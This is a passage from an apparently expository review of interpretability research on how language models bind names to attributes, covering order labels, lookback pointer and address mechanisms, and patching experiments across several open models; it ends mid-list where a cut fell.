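"Second" can mean the second name, the second distinct entity or the second fact, and in most experiments these coincide. Zhou separated the order of names from the order of facts with texts that begin "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. When the question was about a person whose name and fact differed in order like this, the state at the final position was closer to the typical state for the fact's order than to the one for the name's order in 99.2% of cases in Qwen and 96.2% in both Gemma and Llama. Vectors chosen by the order of facts changed Qwen's answer as intended in 65.3% of cases, while vectors chosen by the order of names never did.

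Another of Zhou's experiments fits less well with a grid of entities and relations. The original text says, in four sentences, that Alice eats the apple, Alice carries the pear, Bob eats the plum and Bob carries the peach. A vector that changes the question from Alice's food to Bob's food leads from the first fact to the third. If the text instead gives Alice's food, what Bob carries, what Alice carries and then Bob's food, Alice is still the first person and eating is still the first relation. On a grid numbered by first appearance, the original vector should therefore still work, even though Bob's food is now the fourth fact instead of the third.

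Zhou tested this arrangement and one in which Bob comes first, where the grid would require the opposite vector. Under the grid, the original vector should therefore succeed in up to half of all cases. In Qwen it succeeded in 9.0%, while a vector chosen by the new order of the facts succeeded in 69.7%. The fact-order vector also did better in Gemma (40.8% against 17.6%) and Llama (15.7% against 6.2%).

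This doesn't refute Dai and colleagues' finding of cells, because they examined the attribute position in other models and asked a different kind of question. An attribute may have both an entity number and a fact number, and the model may use whichever suits the question. So anyone who decodes "second" has to establish whether it means the second entity or the second fact.

### When order labels emerge

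The labels that Li and Webb swapped in their small models also mark the order of mention. One label was the average state at the final name in prompts that repeat the first entity, and the other was the same average for prompts that repeat the second, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob".

They also tested individual attention heads with two prompts, "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" and "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice". The correct answer to both is "friendly", but Alice comes first in one list and second in the other. They copied each head's output at the final "Alice" from the first prompt into the second. If the output represents her name or the answer, the prediction should stay the same. If it represents "first pair", the prediction should shift towards "tall". Two heads in the first layer had this effect. Their outputs were similar whenever the entity had the same place in the list,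 regardless of the tokens in the prompts.

Li and Webb tracked when labels appeared during training in their other task, in which a model completes patterns such as ABA or ABB. With only 50 tokens, a 12-layer model reached 95% accuracy while swapping its labels still had no effect. The labels appeared after about 6.5 times as many training steps. With 500 tokens or more, accuracy and labels developed together. A model can therefore do well on a task before it has general labels.

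Zhou found the opposite order in checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, a full-sized open language model. After 5 billion training tokens, swapping two people's facts hardly changed the difference between the model's representations of the questions about them (cosine 0.98), as if the model represented the question by name. By 42 billion tokens, the swap reversed this difference (cosine −0.61), although the model still answered only about half of the questions correctly.

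## How a lookback retrieves the attribute

An order label such as "second" can identify the right country or box, but the model still has to get from the label to a word at the final position. Prakash and colleagues traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct does this in the earlier stories about characters and drinks. At several stages they found the same operation, which they call a *lookback*, in which a later token retrieves information from an earlier one because both hold a copy of the same label.

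### Pointer, address and payload

A lookback starts with a piece of information at an early token, such as the label "second character" at a name. Attention copies this information, the *source reference*, to two later tokens. At the earlier one, the copy serves as an *address* and sits beside the *payload*, the information the model may need later. At the later one, the copy serves as a *pointer*. To fetch the payload, the token with the pointer attends to the token with the matching address and copies the payload from it.

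Ordinary attention can do all of this. For a token t with a pointer and an earlier token s, an attention head computes

score(t, s) = (W_Q r_t) · (W_K r_s) / √d

output at t = W_O Σ_s α(t, s) W_V r_s

Here r_t and r_s are the residual streams at the two tokens, d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the weights α(t, s) are proportional to e raised to the score. W_Q turns the pointer into a query and W_K turns the address into a key. The pointer and the address can differ as long as they give a high score after these transformations. W_V and W_O determine what the head copies, so the payload can be quite different from the label that led to it. If the right token scores 6 and the only other candidate scores 0, the right token's weight is about 403 times the other's, and it gets 99.8% of the head's attention.

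Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn to do this because they process a story before they reach the question, and can't work out the answer to every possible question in advance. But they can store labels beside information that is likely to matter and retrieve it later.

Lookbacks resemble *induction heads*, attention heads that help a model continue repeated text. If "Carla Jones" appears early in a text and "Carla" appears again later, an induction head finds the token that followed the first "Carla" and raises the probability of "Jones". The model only needs to copy "Carla" to the token "Jones", because the second "Carla" already matches that copy. In a lookback, the model has to copy the label both to the token that holds the information and to the token that retrieves it.

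### One story, two lookbacks

The stories come from CausalToM, a dataset that Prakash and colleagues built for these experiments. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and the instructions tell the model that characters have beliefs only about actions they performed or could observe. The correct answer to "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" is therefore "coffee". If the question asks about the bottle instead, the correct answer is "unknown". The prompt ends with "Answer:", so the colon is the final token.

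The experiments used new stories because patching requires pairs of texts that differ in a controlled way. In an existing dataset, a story might have someone open a gate to release a flood, and the rest of the story would make no sense if the gate stayed shut. In the new dataset, CausalToM, the characters, containers and contents can each change without affecting the others.

Prakash and colleagues wrote their hypothesis as an algorithm. It uses the ordering IDs that Dai, Heinzerling and Inui had found, with a separate count for characters, containers and drinks:

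1. The model labels Bob, the bottle and beer as the first of their kinds, and Carla, the cup and coffee as the second.
2. At "coffee", it stores copies of the labels of Carla and the cup. These are the address, and the payload beside them is coffee's own label, "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their labels to those words and from there to the colon, where they form a pointer.
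4. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", and the colon receives the label "second drink". This is the *binding lookback*.
5. "Second drink" now serves as a pointer itself. It matches the same label at "coffee", and the colon receives the word. This is the *answer lookback*.

The colon attends to "coffee" twice, once to retrieve its label and once to retrieve the word itself. The label is the payload of the binding lookback and the address of the answer lookback.

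The algorithm does not cover the case where the pointer matches neither drink. A question about Carla and the bottle, for example, produces a pointer containing "second character" and "first container". The right answer is "unknown", but the published pseudocode has no step that produces it. Attention weights always add up to one, so a failed match alone would not give the later layers at the colon any signal that nothing was found.

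### What the colon holds before the answer

Prakash and colleagues tested the last step first, in the experiment described earlier that changed the answer from coffee to tea or beer. They paired the original story with one with the order reversed, so that Carla fills the cup with tea before Bob fills the bottle with another drink. The question in both is about Carla and the cup. For 80 such pairs, they replaced the colon's hidden state in the original run with the one from the reversed story's run, one layer at a time.

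Between layers 34 and 52, the answer consistently changed to beer, the first drink in the original story. If the colon had held Carla's name at those layers, the model would have found her drink in the original story and still answered coffee. After layer 56, the answer changed to tea in all 80 cases, so the answer lookback must happen between layers 52 and 56.

The same test worked on BigToM, an existing dataset of more varied stories. In one pair of stories, the right answer was "almond milk" in the original and "thrilling plot" in the other. Replacing the original's final-position state with the other story's at layers 33 to 51 changed the answer to "oat milk", the other option in the original. Doing so after layer 59 changed it to "thrilling plot". A pointer from an unrelated story can therefore still select an option in the original. BigToM allowed only some of the tests, and Prakash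 and colleagues call these results preliminary.

The beer result shows that the colon holds an order label, but not whether the label belongs to the character, the container or the drink. In the reversed story, Carla, the cup and her drink all come first, so a colon that still held "first character" and "first container" would lead to beer, as would one that held "first drink". Testing whether the binding lookback is a separate step requires looking at the drinks as well.

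### The address beside the drink

For the drinks, Prakash and colleagues used two stories with the same characters, containers and drinks but reversed the order of the sentences, so "beer" was the first drink in one story and the second in the other. They replaced the model's state at "beer" in one story with its state at "beer" in the other, and did the same for "coffee". Each swap was between states at the same word, so only what the model had added to the word could change the answer.

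After the replacement, the question still produces a pointer to the second character and container, but the matching address is now at "beer", so the model should answer beer instead of coffee. The replacement worked best at layers 33 to 38. In earlier layers, the states represented the drinks but not yet their place in the story, and replacing those states did not switch the answer.

The attribute position therefore holds labels for the character and the container as well as the drink. This agrees with the grid Dai and colleagues found, in which an attribute's state encodes the number of its entity. But the replacement moved the address and the payload together, so it doesn't show how the model separates them within the state.

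The upper end of the range is harder to explain. It would fit a binding lookback that finishes by about layer 38, but the replacement also moved the drinks' own labels, which the answer lookback needs until layer 52 or later. On the hypothesized account, the replacement should therefore have kept working for about another dozen layers. Prakash and colleagues don't discuss this discrepancy. It makes the step from the character's label to the drink's label less certain than the step from a label to the word.

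### Why the drinks have to stay frozen

The labels in the address and the pointer should both come from the characters and containers in the story. To test this, Prakash and colleagues again used a story with the order reversed and new drinks. They replaced the states at "Bob", "Carla", "bottle" and "cup" in the original with those from the reversed story, where Carla and the cup come first. They froze the states at the drinks at their original values.

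This changed the answer from coffee to beer at layers 20 to 34. Repeating the experiment without freezing the drinks largely eliminated the switch, for the reason shown in the table.

| | Original | Names and containers replaced, drinks frozen | Names and containers replaced, drinks recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer for Carla and the cup | second | first | first |
| Address at "beer" | first | first | second |
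| Address at "coffee" | second | second | first |
| Answer | coffee | beer | coffee |

When the model recomputes the drinks, it copies the new labels to both the pointer and the addresses, so Carla's pointer matches "coffee" again. Similarly, in Feng and Steinhardt's experiments, swapping the labels of the people and the countries together restored the original answers. A researcher who patched the names without freezing the drinks would see almost no change and might wrongly conclude that the names play no part in the binding.

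Prakash and colleagues also swapped only the characters' labels, leaving the containers and the addresses unchanged. The question paired a character with the other character's container, so the right answer was originally "unknown". After the swap, the pointer matched a drink and the model answered with that drink. Replacing the state at either the character's name or the container in the question had the same effect. The pointer therefore passes through these two words before it reaches the colon.

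### A location needs a layer as well as a token

| Position | Layers | What the replacement carries |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and containers in the story | 20–34 | Their own order labels |
| Drinks | 33–38 | Labels of the character and container, and of the drink |
| Colon | 34–52 | An order label that selects the drink |
| Colon | After 56 | The drink itself |

In this model, the final position, a colon, contains different information at different layers. At layer 40, it has a label that is useful only together with the story it came from. At layer 60, it has a word that makes sense without the story, and a probe could read "coffee" from it. A probe for the drink at layer 40 might therefore fail even though the model already has what it needs to find the answer, while a probe for order at that layer could succeed without revealing which drink the model will name.

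The same applies to the drinks. The state at "coffee" represents coffee from the start, but it contains the link to Carla only after the model has formed her label and copied it. Someone who looks for the owner at that token in an early layer may find nothing.

These ranges show where a replacement changes the answer in the predicted way, but the information may also exist outside them. Carla's label may well remain at her name after layer 34. By then the model has copied it, so changing the original no longer affects the answer to this question.

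Prakash and colleagues also narrowed down the part of each state that matters. They computed the main directions of variation in the states from 500 examples, learned which of them to exchange, and replaced only that part:

h_new = P h_c + (I − P) h_o

P keeps the part of a vector that lies along the chosen directions, and I − P keeps the rest. h_c is the state from the other run, and h_o is the original state. At the colon token, exchanging only the part along the chosen directions worked as well as exchanging the whole state, for both the pointer and the word. But the directions for the same kind of information differed significantly between CausalToM and BigToM, so a decoder fitted to the order label in one set of stories might fail in the other, even at the right token and layer.

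The overall pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, although Prakash and colleagues replaced only whole states in these models. They tested only the Qwen model with three characters, three containers and three drinks instead of two of each, and it again showed both lookbacks. All these experiments used questions that the models answered correctly. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95% of the basic CausalToM questions correctly, compared with 72% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, so the results give little evidence about how weaker models handle the task or why they fail.

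### When one character can see another

Some CausalToM stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla cannot observe his. Bob then knows that the cup contains coffee, although he didn't fill it. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a *visibility lookback*. The model forms a label for the relation between the two characters and places one copy at the sentence about who can see whom and another at the tokens of the question. When the copies match, the question's tokens receive information about the character who was seen.

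One experiment used stories in which the character in the question can't see the other character, so the answer is "unknown", and inserted states from versions in which he can see him. Replacing the states of the visibility sentence made the model answer with the character's new belief at layers 10 to 23. Replacing those of the question and the answer prompt had this effect only after layer 31. Neither replacement worked alone in the layers between, but replacing both sets together worked from layer 10 onwards.

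Prakash and colleagues explain the gap as a mismatch between the address and the pointer. Between layers 24 and 31, replacing only the sentence changes only the address, and replacing only the question changes only the pointer. However, a gap could also appear without any pointer if the model copied the information from the sentence to the question over several layers, because a replacement halfway through would change only part of what arrives. The evidence for the visibility lookback is therefore weaker than the evidence for the answer lookback, for which a patch produced a specific third answer.

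They are also unsure what its payload is, but their best guess is the ordering ID of the character who was seen, which the model could use to find that character's drink. When they stopped the visibility sentence from attending to earlier sentences, the replacements worked less often, so the model must collect something there. They couldn't determine what with only two characters.

A text can also state a belief outright, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue". Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, compared such beliefs with ones that a model has to infer from what a character saw. They looked for directions in the hidden state at the answer token that control which colour the model names. Directions fitted to one kind of belief also controlled the other, with 74% to 97% of their usual effect in models without instruction training,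 so the colour ends up in much the same part of the state for both. Changing whom the character saw changed 99% of the inferred beliefs but hardly any of the stated ones.

Steele and colleagues found other directions that determine whether the model reports the character's belief or reality. Exchanging these between runs made a model switch between the two without bringing over a colour from the other run. A pointer would behave this way, and they say what they found may be close to the pointer in a lookback. But they intervened on the residual stream, and they note that showing the two are the same would require a test on the queries and keys that attention compares.

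### An earlier circuit for objects in boxes

The distinction between a pointer and a word comes from earlier work on a simpler task. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave LLaMA-7B lists of what seven boxes contained, with entries such as "The apple is in Box F", followed by "Box F contains the". To find the attention heads that produce the answer, they started from the output and replaced signals between pairs of components with signals from an unrelated list. They kept the connections whose replacement most reduced the probability of the right object.

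The resulting circuit has 72 heads in four groups. The first group, at the letter F in the list, seems to collect information from that part of the text, though its exact function remained unclear. The second group, at F in the question, reads this information, and the third moves it to the final position. There the information changes the queries of the fourth group, whose heads attend to "apple" and copy it. When the outputs of all other heads were set to their averages, the circuit answered 66% of the questions correctly, the same as the full model. Randomly chosen circuits of the same size answered almost none correctly.

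To find out what the heads in the middle groups carry, the researchers used a test much like the one that produced the answer "beer". In the first list, a document is in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and the question is about Box X. In the second, a book is in Box A, a cup in Box B and a computer in Box C, and the question is about Box C. Copying the heads' outputs from the second run into the first should make the model answer "computer" if they carry the object, or "cross" if they carry its place in the list, since both objects come third. About 70% of the heads in the two middle groups carried the place, whereas those in the last group carried the object.

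In these lists the attribute comes before the entity. The letter F follows "apple", so the architecture allows the model to store the apple at F. The circuit suggests that the model still takes the object from the object's own token and uses F only to find it. The answer lookback does the same, and the later work on CausalToM added an account of where the pointer comes from and how two labels can form one address.

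Oh and Demberg use the same terms to describe boxes whose contents are swapped. On their account, when the question arrives, the model combines the original labels with the information about the swap and redirects the pointer. A decoder that matched the labels in the original list would therefore recover what was in each box before the swap.

### Pointers into a picture

The sequence of request, pointer and answer also appears in a model that reads images. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct a strip of four panels, each with a letter inside a shape. A typical question is "What is the letter inside the star?", and the prompt ends with "Answer:". They paired each run with another that had the same shapes in a different order, new letters and a question about a different shape, such as the heart.

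Suppose a state from the heart run is inserted into the star run. If the state holds the finished answer, the model should give the letter from the heart run's image. If it holds the request, the model should give the letter that goes with the heart in the star run's image. If it holds a pointer, the model should give the letter in the star run's panel that has the same position as the heart's panel in the heart run.

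At the word for the shape, the inserted state carried the request up to layer 15. Around layer 20 it carried the pointer, though only in 36% of cases. At the colon, inserting a state changed almost nothing up to layer 20. The inserted state carried the pointer at layers 23 to 29, most often at layer 24 (79% of cases). From layer 30 it carried the letter in at least 95% of cases. The state at the colon thus holds first a pointer and then the answer, much as it does in Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

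Gandikota and colleagues also tested the attention match directly, at the word for the shape. Replacing only the queries of eight heads made the model look up the heart in its own image in 81% of cases. When a largely overlapping set of eight heads read the keys from the other image, the model looked up the star at the star's position in that image in 83% of cases. Changing both queries and keys moved the lookup to the panel that held the heart in the other run in 95% of cases. Prakash and colleagues had inferred such a match from the effects of replacing hidden states.

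A list of several letters shows even more clearly that one token's contents change from layer to layer. When several panels contain the shape, the model writes their letters separated by commas. Gandikota and colleagues copied the state of one of these commas to the colon of a run in which the model had not written anything yet. At layers 13 to 18, the comma's state carried the number of letters already written. At layers 20 and 21 it carried the panel that the last letter came from, at layers 22 to 28 the next panel, and from layer 30 the next letter.

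The pattern differs from the lookbacks in CausalToM in two respects. First, the model has more than one route to the answer. It still answered correctly in 99.7% of cases when the colon could not attend to the word for the shape, and in 91% when the tokens between that word and the colon could not attend to it. With both routes blocked, accuracy fell to 25%. Second, the tokens in between collect the letter itself before the colon does. Replacing the state of any one of these tokens had no effect on the answer, so patching single tokens would not have revealed their role.

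The other difference is what the model matches. In CausalToM, the pointer and the address are copies of one label for order. Here, the word "star" matches a panel because the panel contains a star. That match gives a place in the image, which then serves as the pointer to the letter. Matching by content is also possible in text, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that language models use both the queried word and its place in the list to find what belongs to that word.

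## Links by word and by direct pointer in longer lists

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested lists of up to 20 statements to find out what models do in the middle of longer lists, where order labels become unreliable. They propose that models also search by word and sometimes follow a pointer to the answer's own token.

### Three mechanisms and one patch

A *group* here means the words that a statement joins, so "Ann loves ale" contains the group Ann and ale. All three mechanisms are lookbacks, but the final position holds a different pointer in each. In the *positional mechanism*, which is retrieval by order label, it holds the number of the group that contains the queried word, and the model takes the answer from the group with that number. In the *lexical mechanism*, it holds the queried word, and the model takes the answer from the group that contains this word. In the *reflexive mechanism*,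 it holds a pointer to the answer's token, and the model retrieves the answer from that token.

Normally all three mechanisms lead to the same word. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote pairs of texts in which a single patch makes each one predict a different answer. In their example, the first text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. In the second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They replace the hidden state at the final position in the first run with the one from the second.

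| Mechanism | What the patch brings from the second text | What it finds in the first text | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | "Second group" | Joe loves jam | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | Ann loves ale | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | "pie", now in the third group | pie |

If the patch has no effect, the model still answers tea. Pie is also the correct answer in the second run, so a patch that brought over the finished answer would produce the same result as one that brought over a pointer to it.

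### When the answer comes before the queried word

In "Tim loves tea", "tea" comes after "Tim", so attention can copy Tim's name to "tea" while the model processes the text. To answer "What does Tim love?", the model can then search for a token marked with Tim's name (the address) and retrieve "tea" (the payload) from it.

When the question is "Who loves tea?", the answer is now "Tim". The hidden states at "Tim" cannot contain "tea", which comes later, so the lexical mechanism cannot find "Tim" by searching for a token marked "tea". The model has to start from the state at "tea", which can contain information about Tim because it comes after "Tim".

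Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that the first "tea" holds a pointer to "Tim" rather than the name itself, which could be copied straight into the answer. The model copies this pointer from "Tim" to "tea" while processing the text. The second "tea", in the question, retrieves the pointer from the first and passes it to the final position, which uses it to find "Tim" and retrieve the name. The mechanism is reflexive in that the pointer comes from the same token it leads to.

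One experiment distinguished a pointer from a finished answer by changing the second text so that its answer appeared nowhere in the first. In the example, Ann would love cod instead of pie. A finished answer would make the model output "cod", whereas a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to refer to in the first text.

They ran this test on Gemma-2-2B with questions about the first word of each group, where the lexical mechanism is unavailable. The model did not give the missing word when they patched the last layer before retrieval, but it did when they patched the next layer. The second result rules out the possibility that the model suppresses any word absent from the text, which would also explain the first result. In another experiment, they left the word in the text but blocked the final position's attention to it. The patch again failed to produce the word at the earlier layer and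 succeeded at the later one.

This is good evidence that the final position holds a pointer before it holds the answer. The pointer must contain something specific to the word rather than a place in the list, because in the original example "pie" belongs to the second group in one text and the third in the other. A probe for the answer might therefore succeed at a layer where the model hasn't retrieved it yet. This differs from the colon in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, where the pointer was only an order label.

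Gur-Arieh and colleagues also disabled the lexical mechanism by replacing the queried name in the second text with one that did not appear in the first, such as Max instead of Ann. The model then had no matching name to find, so it relied on position, and its answers were spread around the group with the right number.

### Lists of twenty groups

They studied nine instruction-tuned models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They tested all nine on two of the ten tasks, and Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on all ten. One task is about objects in boxes. In the other nine, each group has three items, such as John, rock music and the piano in "John performed rock music on the piano", and any of the three can be the answer.

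In Gemma-2-2B, the final position collects the information it needs at layers 16 to 18, and the main results come from patches at layer 18. With 20 groups, the positional mechanism controlled the answer almost alone when the patch indicated the first or last group, but it accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle of the list. Many of the other answers there matched none of the three mechanisms but clustered around the group that the order label indicated. The model seems to record positions in the middle only roughly, well enough to distinguish the tenth group from the second but not from the eleventh.

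Which mechanism compensates depends on the answer's position in its group. The model relies mostly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer comes first, mostly on the lexical mechanism when it comes last, and on both when it is in the middle. One-way attention explains this pattern, because the last word in a group can hold information about the other two, while the first can hold none about either.

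Longer lists also contain more tokens, so text length alone might have blurred the order. Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded lists of 3 to 19 groups with filler until they were as long as a list of 20. The results stayed close to those without padding, so the number of groups matters more than the number of tokens. The blurring also appears in the hidden states. A linear probe could easily recognise the first and last groups, but the states of middle groups overlapped, more so in longer lists.

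Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, tested the positional account on a version of this task. They searched for sets of texts in which at least 98% of pairs gave the predicted answer when patched in either direction, rather than averaging over all patches. In Gemma-2-2B, the account held for the first three groups and the last one, and failed for those in between. This method shows more clearly than averaging that the account's errors are concentrated in the middle of the list. The two studies share an author, Atticus Geiger.

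### Adding the three signals

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula that predicts the model's output after a patch:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ(i_P)²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

σ(i_P) = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

Y_i is the score of the candidate answer in group i, and n is the number of groups. The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to groups i_P, i_L and i_R, which are 2, 1 and 3 in the example with Ann and Tim. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, so the positional mechanism also raises the scores of neighbouring groups. Its width σ can change along the list. The expression 1{i = i_L} equals 1 for group i_L and 0 for all others, and the last term works the same way. The weights w and the constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to data.

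Suppose, using invented numbers, that the positional mechanism adds 2 to its own group, 1 to each neighbour and almost nothing further away, while the lexical mechanism adds 3 and the reflexive one adds 1. After the patch, ale scores 1 + 3 = 4, jam scores 2, pie scores 1 + 1 = 2, and tea scores close to 0. Converting the scores to probabilities gives about 77% for ale and 10% each for jam and pie. In an ordinary run about Joe, all three mechanisms point to the second group, so jam scores 6 and gets about 98%, even though the positional signal is still spread across neighbouring groups. In the paper's experiments, Gemma-2-2B also consistently gave the right answer when the positional mechanism pointed to the same group as the stronger of the other two.

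To fit the formula, they ran 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R and averaged the model's output probabilities within each combination. They used 70% of these averages for fitting and divided the rest between validation and testing. The table shows how closely several versions of the formula match Gemma-2-2B on the music task, measured as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so 1 means identical distributions and 0 means no overlap.

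| Version | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, all probability on one group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

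On average, the full formula scores 0.95, compared with 0.44 for the version that puts all probability on one group and 0.50 for a uniform guess. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the 0.44 version the prevailing view. That comparison understates how useful position is, because the 0.44 version scores badly whenever the model spreads its answers over neighbouring groups. A positional version that also spreads its probability over neighbouring groups scores between 0.69 and 0.84, and between 0.78 and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B on the same task. Much of the improvement therefore comes from describing the positional mechanism better, and the rest comes from adding the other two mechanisms.

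The scores also describe averages, so they don't show how well the formula predicts any single answer. And a plain sum leaves out some observed interactions. When the lexical and positional mechanisms indicate nearby groups, the lexical signal gets stronger and the positional one weaker. The lexical signal gets weaker when the lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicate nearby groups. A formula without these effects still reaches 0.95, so they can't make much difference on average.

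### Up to 10,000 tokens of filler

To make the lists more like ordinary text, Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler such as "this is a known fact" between the groups. They wrote 1,000 filler sentences that introduced nothing the model would need to track. The longest texts had 500 tokens of filler between groups, or about 10,000 in total.

In Gemma-2-2B, the mix of mechanisms stayed much the same even when filler made the text ten times as long. With still more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, while the positional one and the unexplained answers near it increased slightly. At 10,000 tokens, the positional signal was stronger in the second half of the list and had almost disappeared in the first half, except for the first group.

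They suggest this might explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts, a problem known as *lost in the middle*. The model would be relying less on the queried word just as its record of order becomes less reliable. But they measured the mechanisms in one small model on one task, and the filler contained no competing people or objects. In a real document, other names could interfere with the lexical mechanism too. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B did still combine the mechanisms in the same way across 12 phrasings, such as "was left in box" and "ended up in box".

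### Where the signals are before the final position

The final position gets its pointers from somewhere, and the tokens they lead to must hold something that matches. Gur-Arieh and colleagues looked for both by patching the words in the list. One text says "The pen is in box A and the ball is in box Q", and the question is which box the ball is in. They replaced the states at "A" and "Q" with those at the same letters in a second text, which they varied to test each mechanism:

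- For the positional mechanism, the second text states the same facts in reverse order. Each letter keeps its object but changes its place in the list.
- For the lexical mechanism, the second text puts the ball in box A and the pen in box Q. Each letter keeps its place but changes its object.
- For the reflexive mechanism, they used the same second text but asked "What is in Box Q?" If the state at "Q" holds a pointer to its object, the answer should change from ball to pen.

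In the first two tests, an answer that changed from Q to A would show that the model uses the tested information at the letters. In Gemma-2-2B, all three swaps had nearly the same effects as the patches at the final position. The letters held the information for the positional and lexical mechanisms at layers 12 to 19, and the pointer for the reflexive mechanism at layers 6 to 12.

The researchers blocked attention between particular tokens to follow the signals through the question. Blocking attention from the final position to the queried word in layers 11 to 16 made the answers worse.

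| Blocked attention | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| Final position to queried word | 37% |
| Final position to the next token after the queried word | 97% |
| Final position to both | 8% |
| Final position to queried word, and next token to queried word | 6% |

The token after the queried word seems to hold a copy of the signal. This copy makes little difference while the final position can attend to the queried word directly, but it explains why accuracy stays at 37% when that connection is blocked. In the last row, the final position can still attend to the token after the queried word, but that token no longer receives information from the queried word, and accuracy is almost as low as when both connections to the final position are blocked.

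For questions that depend on the reflexive mechanism, they then blocked the queried word from attending to its own earlier mention and to the token after that mention. Doing so in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6%, whereas blocking attention to the other words in the group had no effect. This fits the proposed route, in which the second "tea" gets the pointer to "Tim" from the first.

For questions that can use the lexical mechanism, the queried word needed to attend much less to the words in the groups. Accuracy was 86% when the queried word could not attend to the answer's token in any layer, and 90% when it could not attend to any of the words in the groups. The researchers conclude that the word in the question can serve as the lexical pointer by itself. The extra retrieval in the reflexive mechanism would also explain why the model uses the reflexive signal in earlier layers.

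The 90% result may also mean that the lexical mechanism can answer most of these questions alone, because a queried word that can't attend to its earlier mention can't get its list position from there. This wouldn't follow if another token, such as the one after the queried word, supplied the order label.

### Does the attribute's state identify its owner?

According to Feng and Steinhardt, only the attribute itself and an abstract label at an attribute position affect the answer. The lexical mechanism requires more, because if the model finds "ale" by searching for Ann, the state at "ale" must contain something that matches Ann but not Joe. An order label such as "first" can't do this, because it would be the same whoever came first.

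Besides the swaps in Gemma-2-2B, a study of attention provides evidence for such information. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on lists of nine objects in boxes. For attention heads that find the right box, the researchers measured how queries at the final position vary together with keys at the box letters. They did this separately for letters that matched the question in one respect and letters that didn't, then took the difference to isolate the directions responsible for that match.

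In Llama, order of mention usually took up two or three directions, and the identity of the object in the box took up nine or ten. Swapping either part between two box letters moved some of the head's attention from the correct box to the other, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random directions had almost no effect. The state at a box letter therefore contains both its place in the list and information about the object in the box, and attention uses both. But the test measured attention rather than answers, and it doesn't show that a decoder could recover the word "jam" from those nine or ten directions, which might contain only enough information to distinguish jam from the alternatives.

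List length explains part of the conflict with Feng and Steinhardt. In a list of two, every group is either first or last, and the positional mechanism dominates in those positions. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the labels of France and Thailand, any trace of Alice's name would have stayed at "France", while her label now led to "Thailand". LLaMA-30b almost always followed the label. The mixture formula allows for this, so the result doesn't show that the trace was missing. Li and Webb's label swaps also used only two pairs.

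Feng and Steinhardt's test of factorizability would come out the same whether or not the state at "Italy" contained the name of its owner, Carol. The test replaces the state at "France" with the imported state at "Italy", which removes any trace of Alice at "France". A trace of Carol wouldn't match a question about Alice, so only the order label can still lead to an answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same fallback to order when they used a missing name such as Max.

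One of Feng and Steinhardt's results is hard to reconcile with either explanation. They also erased the differences between labels without replacing any names or countries. If "France" had contained a usable trace of Alice, the model could have found "France" by searching for Alice, and even a weak trace should have helped once the labels no longer differed. But accuracy fell to about chance in both LLaMA-30b and LLaMA-13b.

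Either these older models lack the lexical mechanism, or models rely on it only when lists get longer. All nine models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested used it, whatever their size or family, but they did not test the original LLaMA or Pythia. Running the longer lists on older models may not be practical, because researchers can't learn much about how a model finds pairs when it has already lost track of most of them. Ravulapalli and Chadha measured a median capacity of 3 pairs for 17 models with training recipes from before 2023 and 16 pairs for 12 newer models, although the two groups' capacities overlapped.

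The reverse experiment, erasing the order labels in Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-8B with only two or three pairs, would be easier. If accuracy stayed well above chance, the difference would lie in the models, and if it fell to chance, list length would be the better explanation. For now, the claim that an attribute's state holds only a label for its owner is plausible only for the older models on short lists. In newer models with longer lists, the state also contains information about the owner's identity, which the model uses to find the answer.

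## When one position holds the whole fact

One might conclude from these experiments that a model stores a fact where the text states the attribute, and not at the entity's own tokens. The argument for this claim has six premises:

1. A left-to-right model cannot put later words into the hidden state of an earlier token.
2. The text names the entity before it states the attribute.
3. The attribute is a single token.
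4. The model did not already know the fact from training.
5. When the model needs the attribute, it returns to the original statement instead of reading a copy at a later mention of the entity.
6. Nothing later in the text changes the attribute.

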